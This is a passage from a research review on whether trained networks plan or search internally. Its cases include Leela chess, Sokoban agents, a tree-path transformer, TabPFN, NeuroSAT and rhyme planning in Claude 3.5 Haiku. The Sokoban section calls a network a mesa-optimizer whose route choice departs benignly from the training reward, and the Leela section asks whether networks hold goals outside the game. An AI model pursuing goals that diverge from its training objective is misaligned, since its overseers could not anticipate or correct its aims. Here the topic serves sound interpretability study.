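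In other puzzles, the network ranks the winning move first in an earlier layer and then ranks it lower. All 8,648 failed puzzles mentioned earlier are "forgotten" in this sense. Sandmann and colleagues selected them with the first study's filters and also required that the network find the rest of the line once given the first move. Of these puzzles, 87.3 percent involve a sacrifice and 45.6 percent end in checkmate. In 68.3 percent, the network chooses a quiet move instead.

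The look-ahead machinery works much as usual in these positions. The third move's square again stands out under patching, and setting the single weight in L12H12 to zero again lowers the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles. A probe finds the third move in up to 79 percent of them, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the network gives the winning move a probability of only 5.8 percent, and removing that one weight cuts this to 1.0 percent, so even the small probability depends partly on look-ahead. In 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution still ranks first after the last exchange of information between squares and loses that rank only in the final step, which processes each square separately.

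The researchers think the network has learned to prefer safe play. They scored moves with hand-written measures from an old version of Stockfish, such as king safety and threats, and found that the late layers give more weight to safety than the earlier ones. To test the idea, they steered the network. They used ordinary positions to calculate which change in the activations would make it favor moves that reduce the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations at layer 13 the opposite way. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, well above the rate when they pushed in random directions.

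Some of that gain may have little to do with forgotten solutions. In the general set, the network with the same steering solved 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4 percent of those that no readout had solved. Aggressive moves tend to work in puzzles, so a more aggressive network will do better even when it has no earlier solution to recover. The higher rate on forgotten puzzles suggests that steering also recovers forgotten solutions.

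Sandmann and colleagues also gave the network the position after the winning move and the position after the move it preferred. In 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, its value output rated the position after the winning move higher. The network can therefore usually recognize the better move once it has been played. But the researchers had in effect done a one-move search for the network, so the result doesn't show that it had compared the two positions in its original pass.

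The training target doesn't explain this either, since nearly all of its weight is on the solution, as the previous section noted. In 77.5 percent of cases, the readout just before the final layer has a lower training loss than the network's actual output. Sandmann and colleagues think that such positions probably never came up in training, and that a preference that works well in ordinary games carries over to them. A network trained on a target that rewards calculation can therefore calculate and then discard the result, which makes it harder to infer agency from internal search.

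### Calculation or pattern recognition?

The most direct challenge is *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2024 by a user called p.b. The post argues that Leela has learned to recognize patterns that span several moves. The network might learn, for instance, that a knight move to g6 is often strong when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It would then learn the exceptions one by one, such as a black bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the mate. Such a network would also need to represent whether h4 is available to the rook, so patching h4 would impair it as much as a network that looks ahead. On this view, look-ahead differs from pattern recognition because it also works for combinations that are new to the network.

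Jenner replied in the comments on his post that there is a spectrum between the two. A network might learn the g6 pattern for those exact squares, or for the mirror image as well, or it might learn the general fact that a pawn cannot safely capture if doing so exposes its king. He places Leela somewhere in the middle. He thinks the best evidence that it is more than a catalog of patterns is that the same attention heads are at work across a broad range of positions. His reply has some force, and Cruz's finding that L12H12 serves several depths supports it. But none of the experiments tests the network on a type of combination missing from its training data, which is the case p.b. cares about most.

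p.b. tried to get at this with composed chess problems, which differ from the positions that arise in games. From 193,704 problems on the website of a German association of problem composers, p.b. kept 1,895 that have ordinary rules and only one winning move. Leela's network found the first move in slightly more than half. If it were calculating, longer mates should be harder, yet it solved them more often than shorter ones. It should also become confident once it has found a mate. Its estimated chance of winning was only around 40 percent in the mates it solved, regardless of length, and around 30 percent in those it missed. When White was far behind in material, the estimate dropped to almost nothing, even in problems where the network had chosen the winning move.

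The result for length is hard to interpret because p.b. suggests that composers give shorter mates more surprising first moves, so length and surprise can't be separated in these data. The low estimates are better evidence. They suggest that the network often chose the right first move without having found the mate. Cruz's results make that plausible, because a mate in eight takes 15 half-moves, about twice the farthest look-ahead that Cruz could detect.

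A researcher from the first Leela study gave much the same explanation in a reply under the post: many of the composed problems are probably so hard that Leela gets the first move right partly by luck, because the move looks natural. To avoid such cases, the first study had discarded puzzles that the tiny network could solve. On the remaining puzzles, the value output does depend on the third move's square. p.b. had considered a similar filter but expected critics to object that it selects puzzles on which networks do badly.

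The two sides ended fairly close. p.b. conceded that the results fit a network that relies mostly on pattern recognition and is occasionally helped by look-ahead, but still thought one could rule out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's strength. The researcher who replied wouldn't go that far, but found it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part, and expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. p.b. had earlier proposed an experiment that could help separate the two accounts: train a network to choose moves and predict forced mates, but leave one tactical theme out of the mate examples. A network that looks ahead should still recognize mates with that theme, because it can follow its own moves through to mate. Jenner thought the outcome would depend on how broad the theme was and how much computation the two outputs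 shared.

### A tree search, or a goal?

The experiments are good evidence that Leela's network represents later moves in some sharp tactical positions and that its choice of the current move depends on these representations. The evidence that it runs a general tree search is much weaker. Jenner strongly suspects that the network sometimes compares several lines, but notes in his post that it could instead follow a single promising line and fall back on a safe move if that line fails. The studies also don't show that look-ahead requires copying a search, and researchers have found planning in networks that had no search to copy.

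There is even less evidence about goals. Everything these researchers found inside the network concerns pieces and squares, and none of them tested for a goal outside the game. Jenner expects any search in Leela to be specific to chess and full of rules of thumb, and he thinks the network could carry it out without representing the aim of winning anywhere. He considers it quite unlikely that Leela contains a general-purpose search that could be redirected to a different goal. He also wrote that the results so far would not show whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing some other objective that usually goes along with winning.

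## Which features of game training are needed for internal planning?

Leela's training has five features that might lead a network to look ahead: a search program as teacher, a win-or-lose result, an opponent, data from self-play, and outputs that are actions. Because these features occur together, studying Leela alone can't show which ones matter. Networks trained without some of them are more useful for this question. For example, if a network trained without an opponent still plans, then planning doesn't require an opponent.

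### Plans in a puzzle with no opponent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) and *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) study networks that learned the game by trial and error. The agent gained a point for each box it pushed onto a target and ten more for finishing the level, and it lost a little for every step. Training made actions more likely when they led to more reward than the network had predicted. No search program supplied good moves, and nobody gave the agent a model of the rules, which is why researchers call this training model-free.

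Both groups used the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a 2019 design with three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board. The network runs through its layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move, so it can continue from where it left off. The version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has about 1.3 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as Leela.

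Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might store a plan as a kind of map. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to both. The probes worked well even though each used only the 32 activations for its own square. In the second layer, their F1 scores for the four push directions were between 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Probes given only the contents of the square scored 0 for three of the directions and 0.31 for the fourth. The researchers also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of upcoming actions in order, but probes for such a list did only slightly better than probes on the raw board.

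To test whether the map guides the agent, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they made this change in the last layer, the agent solved 98.8 percent of the levels by walking the long way round. It also pushed a box the long way in 80.6 percent of the levels where the box could take either route. Patterns of similar size from untrained probes succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of levels, respectively.

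These were simple handmade levels. Taufeeque and colleagues intervened on difficult standard levels and redirected a box in 49.3 percent of attempts. When they tried all three alternative directions for a box, at least one worked in 82.5 percent of cases. The network seemed to resist pushes that would have trapped the box, and once the interventions stopped, it usually formed and followed a better plan. This suggests that the network keeps recalculating its plan as it plays.

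### What extra thinking time changes

Because the DRC carries its activations forward, researchers can give it more time by holding the agent still while the network keeps processing the same board. Bush and colleagues did this for five steps, which added 15 runs through the layers, and the map became steadily more accurate at predicting the agent's later actions. They also examined the network at many points early in training and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the map had formed.

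Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) report that six extra steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7 percent. The benefit was greatest in levels with long solutions. In levels that the agent could solve only with the extra steps, its usual mistake without them was to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early, before the network had computed where the other boxes would go.

The trained agent also takes extra time unprompted, sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box even though every step reduces its reward. The researchers recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of them beginning in the first five steps of a level. The map tends to be poor when a cycle starts and to improve faster than usual while it lasts. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early cycles. The researchers also trained new agents that could stand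 still for a smaller penalty than moving, and standing still replaced many of the circling steps. Some cycles are probably accidents, but the rest seem to give the network time to finish its plan before it makes a push that it can't undo.

### Does the Sokoban network search?

A network can improve a single plan without comparing alternatives. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their network did not search in the sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They looked for a stored value for each plan and found none. The levels that required the most work from a standard search algorithm also did not match the levels on which the network needed more time.

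In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went further and read the plan and much of the planning procedure directly from the network's activations and weights. Of the 96 channels (32 in each layer, with one activation per square), 59 hold parts of the plan. For example, one channel might be active wherever a box will move right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the success rate fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, while doing it to a random 37 of the plan channels lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the larger number of plan channels explains only part of the difference.

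The network starts by marking a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading toward each target. Its weights then extend these segments square by square until they meet. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. When a segment reaches one, the same weights that extended the path carry the negative signal back along it and erase the last few squares, so another route can take over. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and one faded within a few steps. When the researchers set the weights connecting the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they had trained independently.

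This is better evidence of search than anyone has found in Leela, because the network builds competing routes, rejects some and settles on one. It differs from the search that the 2024 paper looked for, since the network doesn't appear to calculate a total value for each complete plan. It usually takes the shorter of two routes because that one connects to the target sooner. The training reward penalizes every step, but the activations don't record how long a route is, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained network that pursues a goal through internal reasoning, and describe the mismatch with the reward as benign. The mismatch affects how the network ranks routes within a level, and these experiments show no sign of an aim outside the puzzle.

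### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

The Sokoban agents still had a reward and learned from their own play. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a network trained without either. The network, a six-layer transformer, learned from 150,000 randomly generated trees, each with 16 numbered nodes and at most two branches below any node. For each tree, it received the connections in shuffled order, the root, and a goal at the end of a branch. It learned to predict the path from root to goal, one node at a time, by imitating correct answers. On 15,000 new trees, it got the whole path right 99.7 percent of the time.

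The first step is the hardest to choose. Suppose the root is node 5, with nodes 2 and 9 below it, and the goal, node 7, is below node 9. Nothing about nodes 2 and 9 themselves shows which to choose, but only one path leads up from the goal, so the network works backward from 7 to 9 to 5. This method is called backward chaining. The network's first layer links each node to the one above it, and each later layer can then climb one more level from the goal. With six layers, the network can climb up to five levels before it has to output the next node.

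The researchers tested this account with causal scrubbing, a stricter form of patching. If the account is right, the attention head in the third layer should supply only the goal's grandparent, the node two levels above it. Replacing the head's output with its output on any other tree where the goal has the same grandparent should then make no difference. The researchers made such swaps for each head, and the network kept close to 100 percent of its performance on paths of up to five steps.

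For longer paths, the network also climbs from several additional nodes at the same time, stores the results at other positions in its input, and then joins the pieces. When that isn't enough, it uses a rule of thumb, checking which nodes lie directly below the current one and whether they are dead ends.

So the network derives later nodes on the path and uses them to choose the next one, which is a kind of look-ahead. For short paths, though, this isn't search, because climbing from the goal never requires choosing between alternatives. In a full binary tree with three levels below the root, a search from the top might have to check eight leaves, whereas climbing from the goal takes three steps. The network learned the easier method, and networks may do the same on other problems that seem to call for search.

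### Engine evaluations without self-play

The chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's scores lacks a different set of features. Its teacher was a search program and its game has an opponent, but it was trained without self-play and doesn't output a move. It receives a position and one move and predicts which of 128 ranges the move's chance of winning falls into. A small program chooses each move by running the network on every legal move and picking the one with the highest expected value.

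This network solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 88.6 percent for Leela's policy output alone. Puzzle scores measure only how well a network plays, so this result doesn't show that it looks ahead at least as well as Leela. The studies that found look-ahead in Leela also examined a network that was trained differently. The small program helps too, because it compares all the legal moves, which a policy network has to do in a single pass.

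The same project could provide an unusually clean test of whether a network is more likely to represent later moves when its output is an action. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks on the same games to predict the value of a position, or to output Stockfish's best move directly. Patching experiments could compare all three kinds of network. The researchers have published their data and the networks' weights, so others could run these experiments.

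### Comparing the networks

The table also includes two networks that Bush and colleagues examined in less detail. One is a Sokoban network that doesn't carry activations from one move to the next. The other is a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, a maze game in which ghosts chase the player.

| Network | Search teacher | Win-or-lose result | Opponent | Self-generated data | Outputs are actions | Evidence from inside the network |
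|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong for look-ahead, weak for tree search |
| Sokoban, recurrent | No | Reward for solving the level | No | Yes | Yes | Strong for plans and for competing routes |
| Sokoban, not recurrent | No | Reward for solving the level | No | Yes | Yes | Moderate: researchers found and altered plans, but the mechanism is unknown |
| Mini PacMan | No | Points for food, pills and ghosts | Ghosts | Yes | Yes | Weak: preliminary probes only |
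| Tree transformer | No | No | No | No | Steps on a path | Strong for chaining, little for comparing alternatives |
| Stockfish-trained transformer | Yes | Only through Stockfish's estimates | Yes | No | No, a value for each move | None in the original paper |

The Sokoban results show that planning doesn't require a search teacher or an opponent. The tree transformer suggests that look-ahead doesn't need a reward or self-generated data either, if following a chain of nodes counts as look-ahead. Search may still need one or both, because the only network here with good evidence of competing candidates had both. It's also unclear whether the outputs have to be actions, since every network in the table with good internal evidence chooses moves or steps toward a goal.

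The table can't show which features matter most, because Leela and the Sokoban networks differ in size, design and game, and researchers studied them with different methods. Some of the difference in evidence may only reflect how easy each network is to interpret. The DRC is small and its activations line up with the board, so researchers could trace the planning procedure in its weights, which nobody has done for Leela. A feature that isn't necessary might still make planning more likely or more sophisticated. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same kind of network on the same game several times, changing one feature at a time.

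### Chains of intermediate states

The networks with good evidence of look-ahead all have tasks whose answers often depend on a chain of intermediate states. In a box-pushing puzzle, whether to push a box now depends on where the other boxes will have to pass later. When the task is to find a path through a tree, the choice of next node depends on every link between that node and the goal. In chess, whether a knight sacrifice works depends on what follows the capture.

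Such tasks may produce planning because a network can't memorize an answer for every tree or Sokoban level, and its training examples cover only a small fraction of them, but it can learn the few steps that connect one state to the next. These steps always work the same way, so a network that learns to apply them repeatedly can handle levels it has never seen. The weights that extend a path by one square in Sokoban do this, as do the heads that climb one level of the tree. This explanation doesn't depend on the task being a game.

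It remains a hypothesis, because none of these studies varied the length of the chain while holding everything else fixed. The tasks also share simple, deterministic rules, and in Sokoban each step affects only neighboring squares, which suits a network whose layers pass information between neighboring squares. The Mini PacMan results are weak evidence that these features matter. Bush and colleagues found little sign of a map covering the whole episode in that network, but they could predict which squares the agent would visit over the next 16 steps. The plan may be shorter because moving ghosts make the distant future harder to foresee.

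A chain of states doesn't guarantee planning either. If a shortcut gives the right answer often enough, the network may learn it instead. The tree network learned a rule of thumb, and learned patterns probably account for much of Leela's strength.

### Depth and recurrence

Following a chain takes several sequential steps, and a network's number of layers limits how many it can take in one pass. The tree transformer shows this limit most clearly, since it needs another method when the goal is more than five levels away. Leela has 15 layers, so the seven half-moves Cruz reported would fit in one pass, but nobody has shown that its layers work through a line one move at a time.

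Recurrence gets around the limit by reusing the same layers. The DRC has only nine layers' worth of computation before each move, yet in the 2024 paper a probe could predict at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The network does this partly by planning from both the box and its target, which roughly halves the steps needed to connect them, and partly by continuing to plan while the agent moves.

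But a network doesn't need recurrence to form a plan. Bush and colleagues trained a Sokoban network with 24 blocks of layers that starts afresh at every move. Probes for box movements became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and those for the agent's own movements up to about the sixteenth, as if the network computed the boxes' routes before the agent's. Adding the probes' patterns changed the agent's route here too, though the researchers had to make them four times as strong. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar network with nine blocks and found that it also computes its plan in one pass. It solved 59.4 percent of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6 percent for the DRC, despite having more than twice as many parameters. This gap is consistent with the idea that reusing layers helps with long plans, though the two designs also differ in other ways.

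More thinking time doesn't always help. The DRC was trained on 10 by 10 boards, and Taufeeque and colleagues tested it on larger ones where it had to push boxes along a zigzag corridor. It solved these up to 15 by 15 but failed on anything bigger, however much thinking time it had. In the later paper, they made the weights that extend a path 1.4 times as strong, and the network then solved a 40 by 40 level. The original weights had apparently been too weak to keep such a long path active.

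A network can also get around the limit on depth by writing down its intermediate steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) applies this to Brinkmann's kind of task with a single-layer transformer. The transformer writes out the path from the goal up to the root and, when it reaches the root, writes the path in reverse. Each written node becomes part of the input for the next step, so the length of the chain no longer depends on the number of layers.

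## Do networks trained to predict probabilities also search internally?

Unlike the networks in the previous section, which choose moves or steps toward a goal, an inference network outputs probabilities. In networks trained on simple statistical problems, researchers have mostly found mechanisms that update or average. But some networks trained only to predict whether a logic puzzle has a solution turned out to find the solution as well.

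The mechanisms differ in how they treat candidate answers. Updating revises one set of probabilities as each piece of evidence arrives, and averaging takes a weighted sum of many pieces of evidence. Iterative optimization improves a single rough answer step by step, while search generates and evaluates several candidates. These categories overlap, since an exact update over a short list of hypotheses also evaluates every one of them. The most important difference for this comparison is whether the network has to generate the candidates itself.

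### Networks with a known right answer

Müller and colleagues, whose networks predict a hidden label from the rest of a dataset, call them prior-data fitted networks (PFNs). The distribution a PFN approximates is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, t) p(t | D) dt

where D is the dataset, x the new case, y its label and t a rule that might have produced the data. The integral averages the predictions of all possible rules, weighting each rule by its posterior probability. The network outputs only this average, so it may never compute the posterior over the rules.

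Suppose half the coins in a bag are fair and half land heads 80 percent of the time. If a coin drawn at random lands heads once, the posterior probability that it is biased is 61.5 percent, and the probability that it lands heads again is 0.615 × 0.8 + 0.385 × 0.5, or about 68.5 percent. After more flips, the probability of heads on the next one depends only on the number of heads and tails so far. A network could learn to compute that probability from the two counts without representing either kind of coin.

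*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes a similar shortcut on a larger scale. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters learned to predict substitution ciphers, which match each symbol with a unique partner. With 20 symbols and 16 known pairs, four partners remain for the next symbol, so the exact uncertainty is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. On 2,000 new ciphers, the network's uncertainty differed from the exact value by an average of 0.003 bits. From the outside, the network appears to eliminate hypotheses one step at a time. Crossing off the used symbols gives the same answer, so it doesn't need to consider each of the more than two quintillion possible ciphers.

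Other networks come close to the posterior on harder statistical problems. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to output samples from the posterior itself, and the samples were similar in quality to those from MCMC. However, *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that matching the Bayesian prediction is harder when the data have more dimensions and the prior mixes more components.

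The best-known PFN is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data. Its first version handled 1,000 rows and 100 columns. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the September release handles a million rows and 6,000 columns, has 220 million parameters, and ranks first on seven benchmarks. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) reports that the network can predict the properties of explosives with no further training, although its training tables are synthetic and come from randomly constructed causal models.

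TabPFN's prior is too complicated for anyone to compute the exact posterior, so benchmark scores can't show how closely the network matches that posterior. The scores also depend on how well the synthetic tables resemble real ones. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about the network's reported uncertainty, which depends on the prior its designers chose.

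### Reading beliefs from activations

Matching the posterior doesn't reveal how a network computes it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked inside transformers trained on hidden Markov models. Such a model moves between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. An observer who knows the model can update the probabilities of the hidden states after each symbol:

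new belief = (old belief × T(x)) / (the sum of its entries)

T(x) is a table that gives the probability of moving from one state to another while emitting symbol x, for every pair of states. The second medical test in the earlier example raised the probability from 15.4 percent to 77 percent in much the same way, but here the hidden state can change between observations.

In the main experiment there were three hidden states, so every belief corresponds to a point in a triangle. The beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations to the correct beliefs, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. This also happened when they fitted the map on 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the outputs collapsed to the center of the triangle.

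The network also keeps information that it doesn't need for the next symbol. One process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed, along with the second, to predict the third. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between beliefs well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect) and matched differences in next-symbol predictions poorly (0.31). The network stores facts about the present that will be useful later. This isn't look-ahead as defined earlier, because the network doesn't have to work out a future symbol to predict the current one.

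Exact updating is sequential, whereas a transformer's attention combines all the earlier symbols at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a single-layer transformer deals with this. Its attention starts from the long-run probability of each hidden state S and adds a separate correction for each symbol:

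belief ≈ P(S) + Σᵢ [P(S | symbol i) − P(S)]

Older symbols count for less, and in one network their weight fell by about 45 percent with each step back. Applied to two positive medical tests, the same formula would start at 1 percent and add 14.4 points twice, giving about 30 percent instead of the correct 77 percent. Adding separate adjustments misses how the pieces of evidence reinforce each other. In the transformer, the layer after attention corrects this weighted average into nearly correct beliefs, so the two steps together approximate Bayesian updating.

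### Optimization inside a single pass

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues found a different mechanism. Their networks received a few points from an unknown linear relationship and predicted the value at a new point. The researchers showed that one layer of simplified attention can perform one step of gradient descent, which adjusts a line's slope to reduce its errors. Trained networks behaved much like this construction, with each additional layer acting as another step.

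This is iterative optimization, since the network improves one line and doesn't compare several. With Gaussian priors and noise, it can also give the Bayesian answer, because the single best line makes the same prediction as the average over the infinitely many possible lines, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

### What TabPFN's layers do

Research on TabPFN's internals began only recently. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that the network builds its answers over several layers and that simple probes can read the intermediate results. Probes for an equation's coefficients worked within one dataset but failed on others, which suggests that the network does not encode the coefficients the same way in every dataset. The researchers left causal tests such as activation patching to future work. A later study, *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), intervened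 on the network to find which components cause its predictions.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) describes how PFNs represent the frequencies in their data, meaning how rapidly the values rise and fall. The researchers could convert this representation into a kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel methods typically predict a new value as a weighted sum of known values, with more weight on similar cases. If the network does something like this, its mechanism is close to averaging.

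Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, tested how much sequential computation such networks need. In each of eight networks for tabular data, including TabPFN-3 but not version 3.5, they replaced half of the blocks of layers with one linear map. The median loss across 171 datasets was at most 0.002 in AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. One linear map can't run a search, so the replaced blocks probably weren't running one on most of these datasets.

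Most networks needed the blocks, and fell to around chance when the researchers removed them without adding the map. TabPFN-3 also does much of its computation before these blocks. Depth mattered more on some problems. When Cannistraci and Vogt kept only one block, the largest average loss in the main group of networks was 0.128, on the monks-2 dataset. Its labels follow a logical rule: a case is positive when exactly two of its six features have their first value.

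### NeuroSAT

The results so far suggest that prediction often needs no search. NeuroSAT is the best-known evidence that training for prediction sometimes leads to something close to search. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, trained this network to predict whether a logic formula can be satisfied, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes the whole formula true. For example, (A or B) and (not A or B) and (not B or C) is satisfied when B and C are true. Each bracketed expression is a clause, and each variable or its negation is a literal.

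The network represents a formula as a graph with a node for every clause and every literal. In each iteration, the clauses receive messages from their literals and update their activations, and then the literals receive messages from their clauses and from their own negations. After 26 iterations, the network computes a vote for each literal and averages the votes to get its prediction. It was trained only on the correct yes or no answer for each formula, with a cross-entropy loss like the one used in amortized inference.

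The training formulas had 10 to 40 variables and came in pairs that made it hard to guess from superficial features whether a formula was satisfiable. A program added random clauses until a formula became unsatisfiable, then negated one literal in the last clause to make a satisfiable version. In a 40-variable formula, the two versions differ in only one of about a thousand literals. On new 40-variable formulas, the network was right 85 percent of the time, correctly identifying 96 percent of the unsatisfiable formulas and 73 percent of the satisfiable ones.

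When the network identifies a satisfiable formula, the formula's literals first vote weakly for "unsatisfiable" for several iterations, and then nearly all switch to voting strongly for "satisfiable". At that point, their activations form two clusters, one for true and one for false. Selsam and colleagues tried both ways of labeling the clusters and recovered a valid solution for 70 percent of the satisfiable formulas. That is almost as many as the network identified, so it seems to output "satisfiable" mainly when it has found a solution.

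Searching for a solution is a reasonable way to estimate the probability that a formula is satisfiable. Half the test formulas are satisfiable. If a network classifies 73 percent of those and 4 percent of the others as satisfiable, about 22 percent of the formulas it classifies as unsatisfiable actually have a solution. A well-calibrated network should therefore give a probability of around 22 percent when it has failed to find a solution. This probability depends on how well the network searches, even though the exact answer for every formula is 0 or 1.

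Running the network longer also lets it solve problems far larger than those in its training. On satisfiable problems with 200 variables, it solved under 10 percent in 26 iterations and 25 percent in four times as many. The researchers also translated graph puzzles, such as coloring a map so that no neighbors match, into formulas. In 512 iterations, the network solved 85 percent of the 4,888 that had solutions. A network that only recognized familiar formulas would be unlikely to improve when run longer.

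### Search or repeated improvement?

Selsam and colleagues describe NeuroSAT as performing discrete search. Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024), in *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, found that its behavior resembles iterative optimization. They compared it with semidefinite programming, which replaces each true-or-false variable with an arrow and rotates the arrows until they satisfy as many clauses as possible. As the network runs, the activations of its literals separate into true and false regions, and they tend to score higher on the measure that semidefinite programming maximizes. The network seems to repeatedly revise a single candidate solution that covers all the variables.

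Hůla and colleagues also ran a simplified version of NeuroSAT from different random starting activations. It solved 80 percent of 5,000 satisfiable problems from one start and 89.1 percent from 32 starts. Different starts often led to different solutions, but in this experiment the researchers generated and checked the alternatives. They don't know exactly how the network improves its draft, so it might also reject some partial solutions. NeuroSAT has learned to find solutions, but there is no clear evidence so far that it compares complete candidates.

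Another network, which handles much smaller formulas, does compare them. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer to label formulas with five variables and ten two-literal clauses as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. It was right on 99.76 percent of the test formulas. The first layer reads the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the network outputs "satisfiable". In effect, it checks all 32 possible assignments at once, although faster methods exist for formulas of this kind.

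This is search by the definition used here, though the candidates are built into the network's weights. The approach can't scale far, because each additional variable doubles the number of assignments. The researchers' best description of when the individual neurons fire failed to match the full pattern on about 18 percent of formulas, although substituting it for the neurons changed the final answer on only about 1 percent.

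The training data can change the mechanism a network learns even when the question stays the same. When every unsatisfiable formula in the training data contained one of a few small contradictions, a network with NeuroSAT's design learned to recognize those contradictions and reached 100 percent accuracy on similar formulas. Selsam and colleagues saw no evidence that it had learned a general method. They also trained a version to predict, for each literal, whether some solution includes it. This version made reasonable predictions within a few iterations, with no sudden switch. Of the three networks, it is the closest to one that outputs many separate probabilities, and it showed the least sign of finding one complete solution.

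Networks that predict paths or puzzle steps also vary in their methods. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) proposes that transformers find connections in a graph by merging sets of reachable points at each layer, rather than testing routes one at a time. The shortest-path network in *Spectral Journey* (2025) learned a measure of distance. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) studies a transformer trained on the steps of solved Sudokus. Some of its neurons detect when only one digit can go in a square, so it can fill those squares by elimination, without guessing.

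### Planning in language models

Language models also learn by predicting, and some of them plan. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line ended with "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the model ended the line with "habit". When they inserted a representation of an unrelated word, the model could write a line leading to that word instead.

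The model therefore looks ahead, using a later word to choose earlier ones, and it had at least two candidates available. The experiment doesn't show how it evaluated them. It also can't show that prediction alone produced the planning, because Anthropic had fine-tuned the model to be an assistant after its initial training on text.

Tests on models trained only to predict give mixed results. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine trained models without rewarding them for preparing information for later words. Small language models predicted only slightly worse as a result, which suggests that they mostly compute what is useful for predicting the next word. The drop in performance was greater for larger models.

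*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani et al., 2025) compares Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, before and after fine-tuning. The model improvised on the rhyming task instead of choosing the final word in advance, but it sometimes planned on short programming tasks. Fine-tuning refined planning that was already present, so prediction alone can produce some planning. These results don't show how much planning a large model would learn this way.

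### Hard questions and planning agents

A predictor could acquire internal planning because a question is hard to compute or because it concerns someone who plans. NeuroSAT is an example of the first case. Its formulas don't describe any person or agent, but finding a solution is the most reliable way to know that one exists. The same could happen when a network has to find a scientific theory that fits the data, which can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle. In such a search, the network would test whether assignments satisfy the formula or theories fit the data.

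When a question concerns a planner, the candidates may be actions. To predict a poet's next word, it helps to guess which rhyme the poet is heading for. Leela's network is in a similar position, since its training targets are a search program's choices. A network like this may evaluate actions by how well they serve the agent it is predicting. (Whether that could make the network itself an agent is a separate question, taken up later.)

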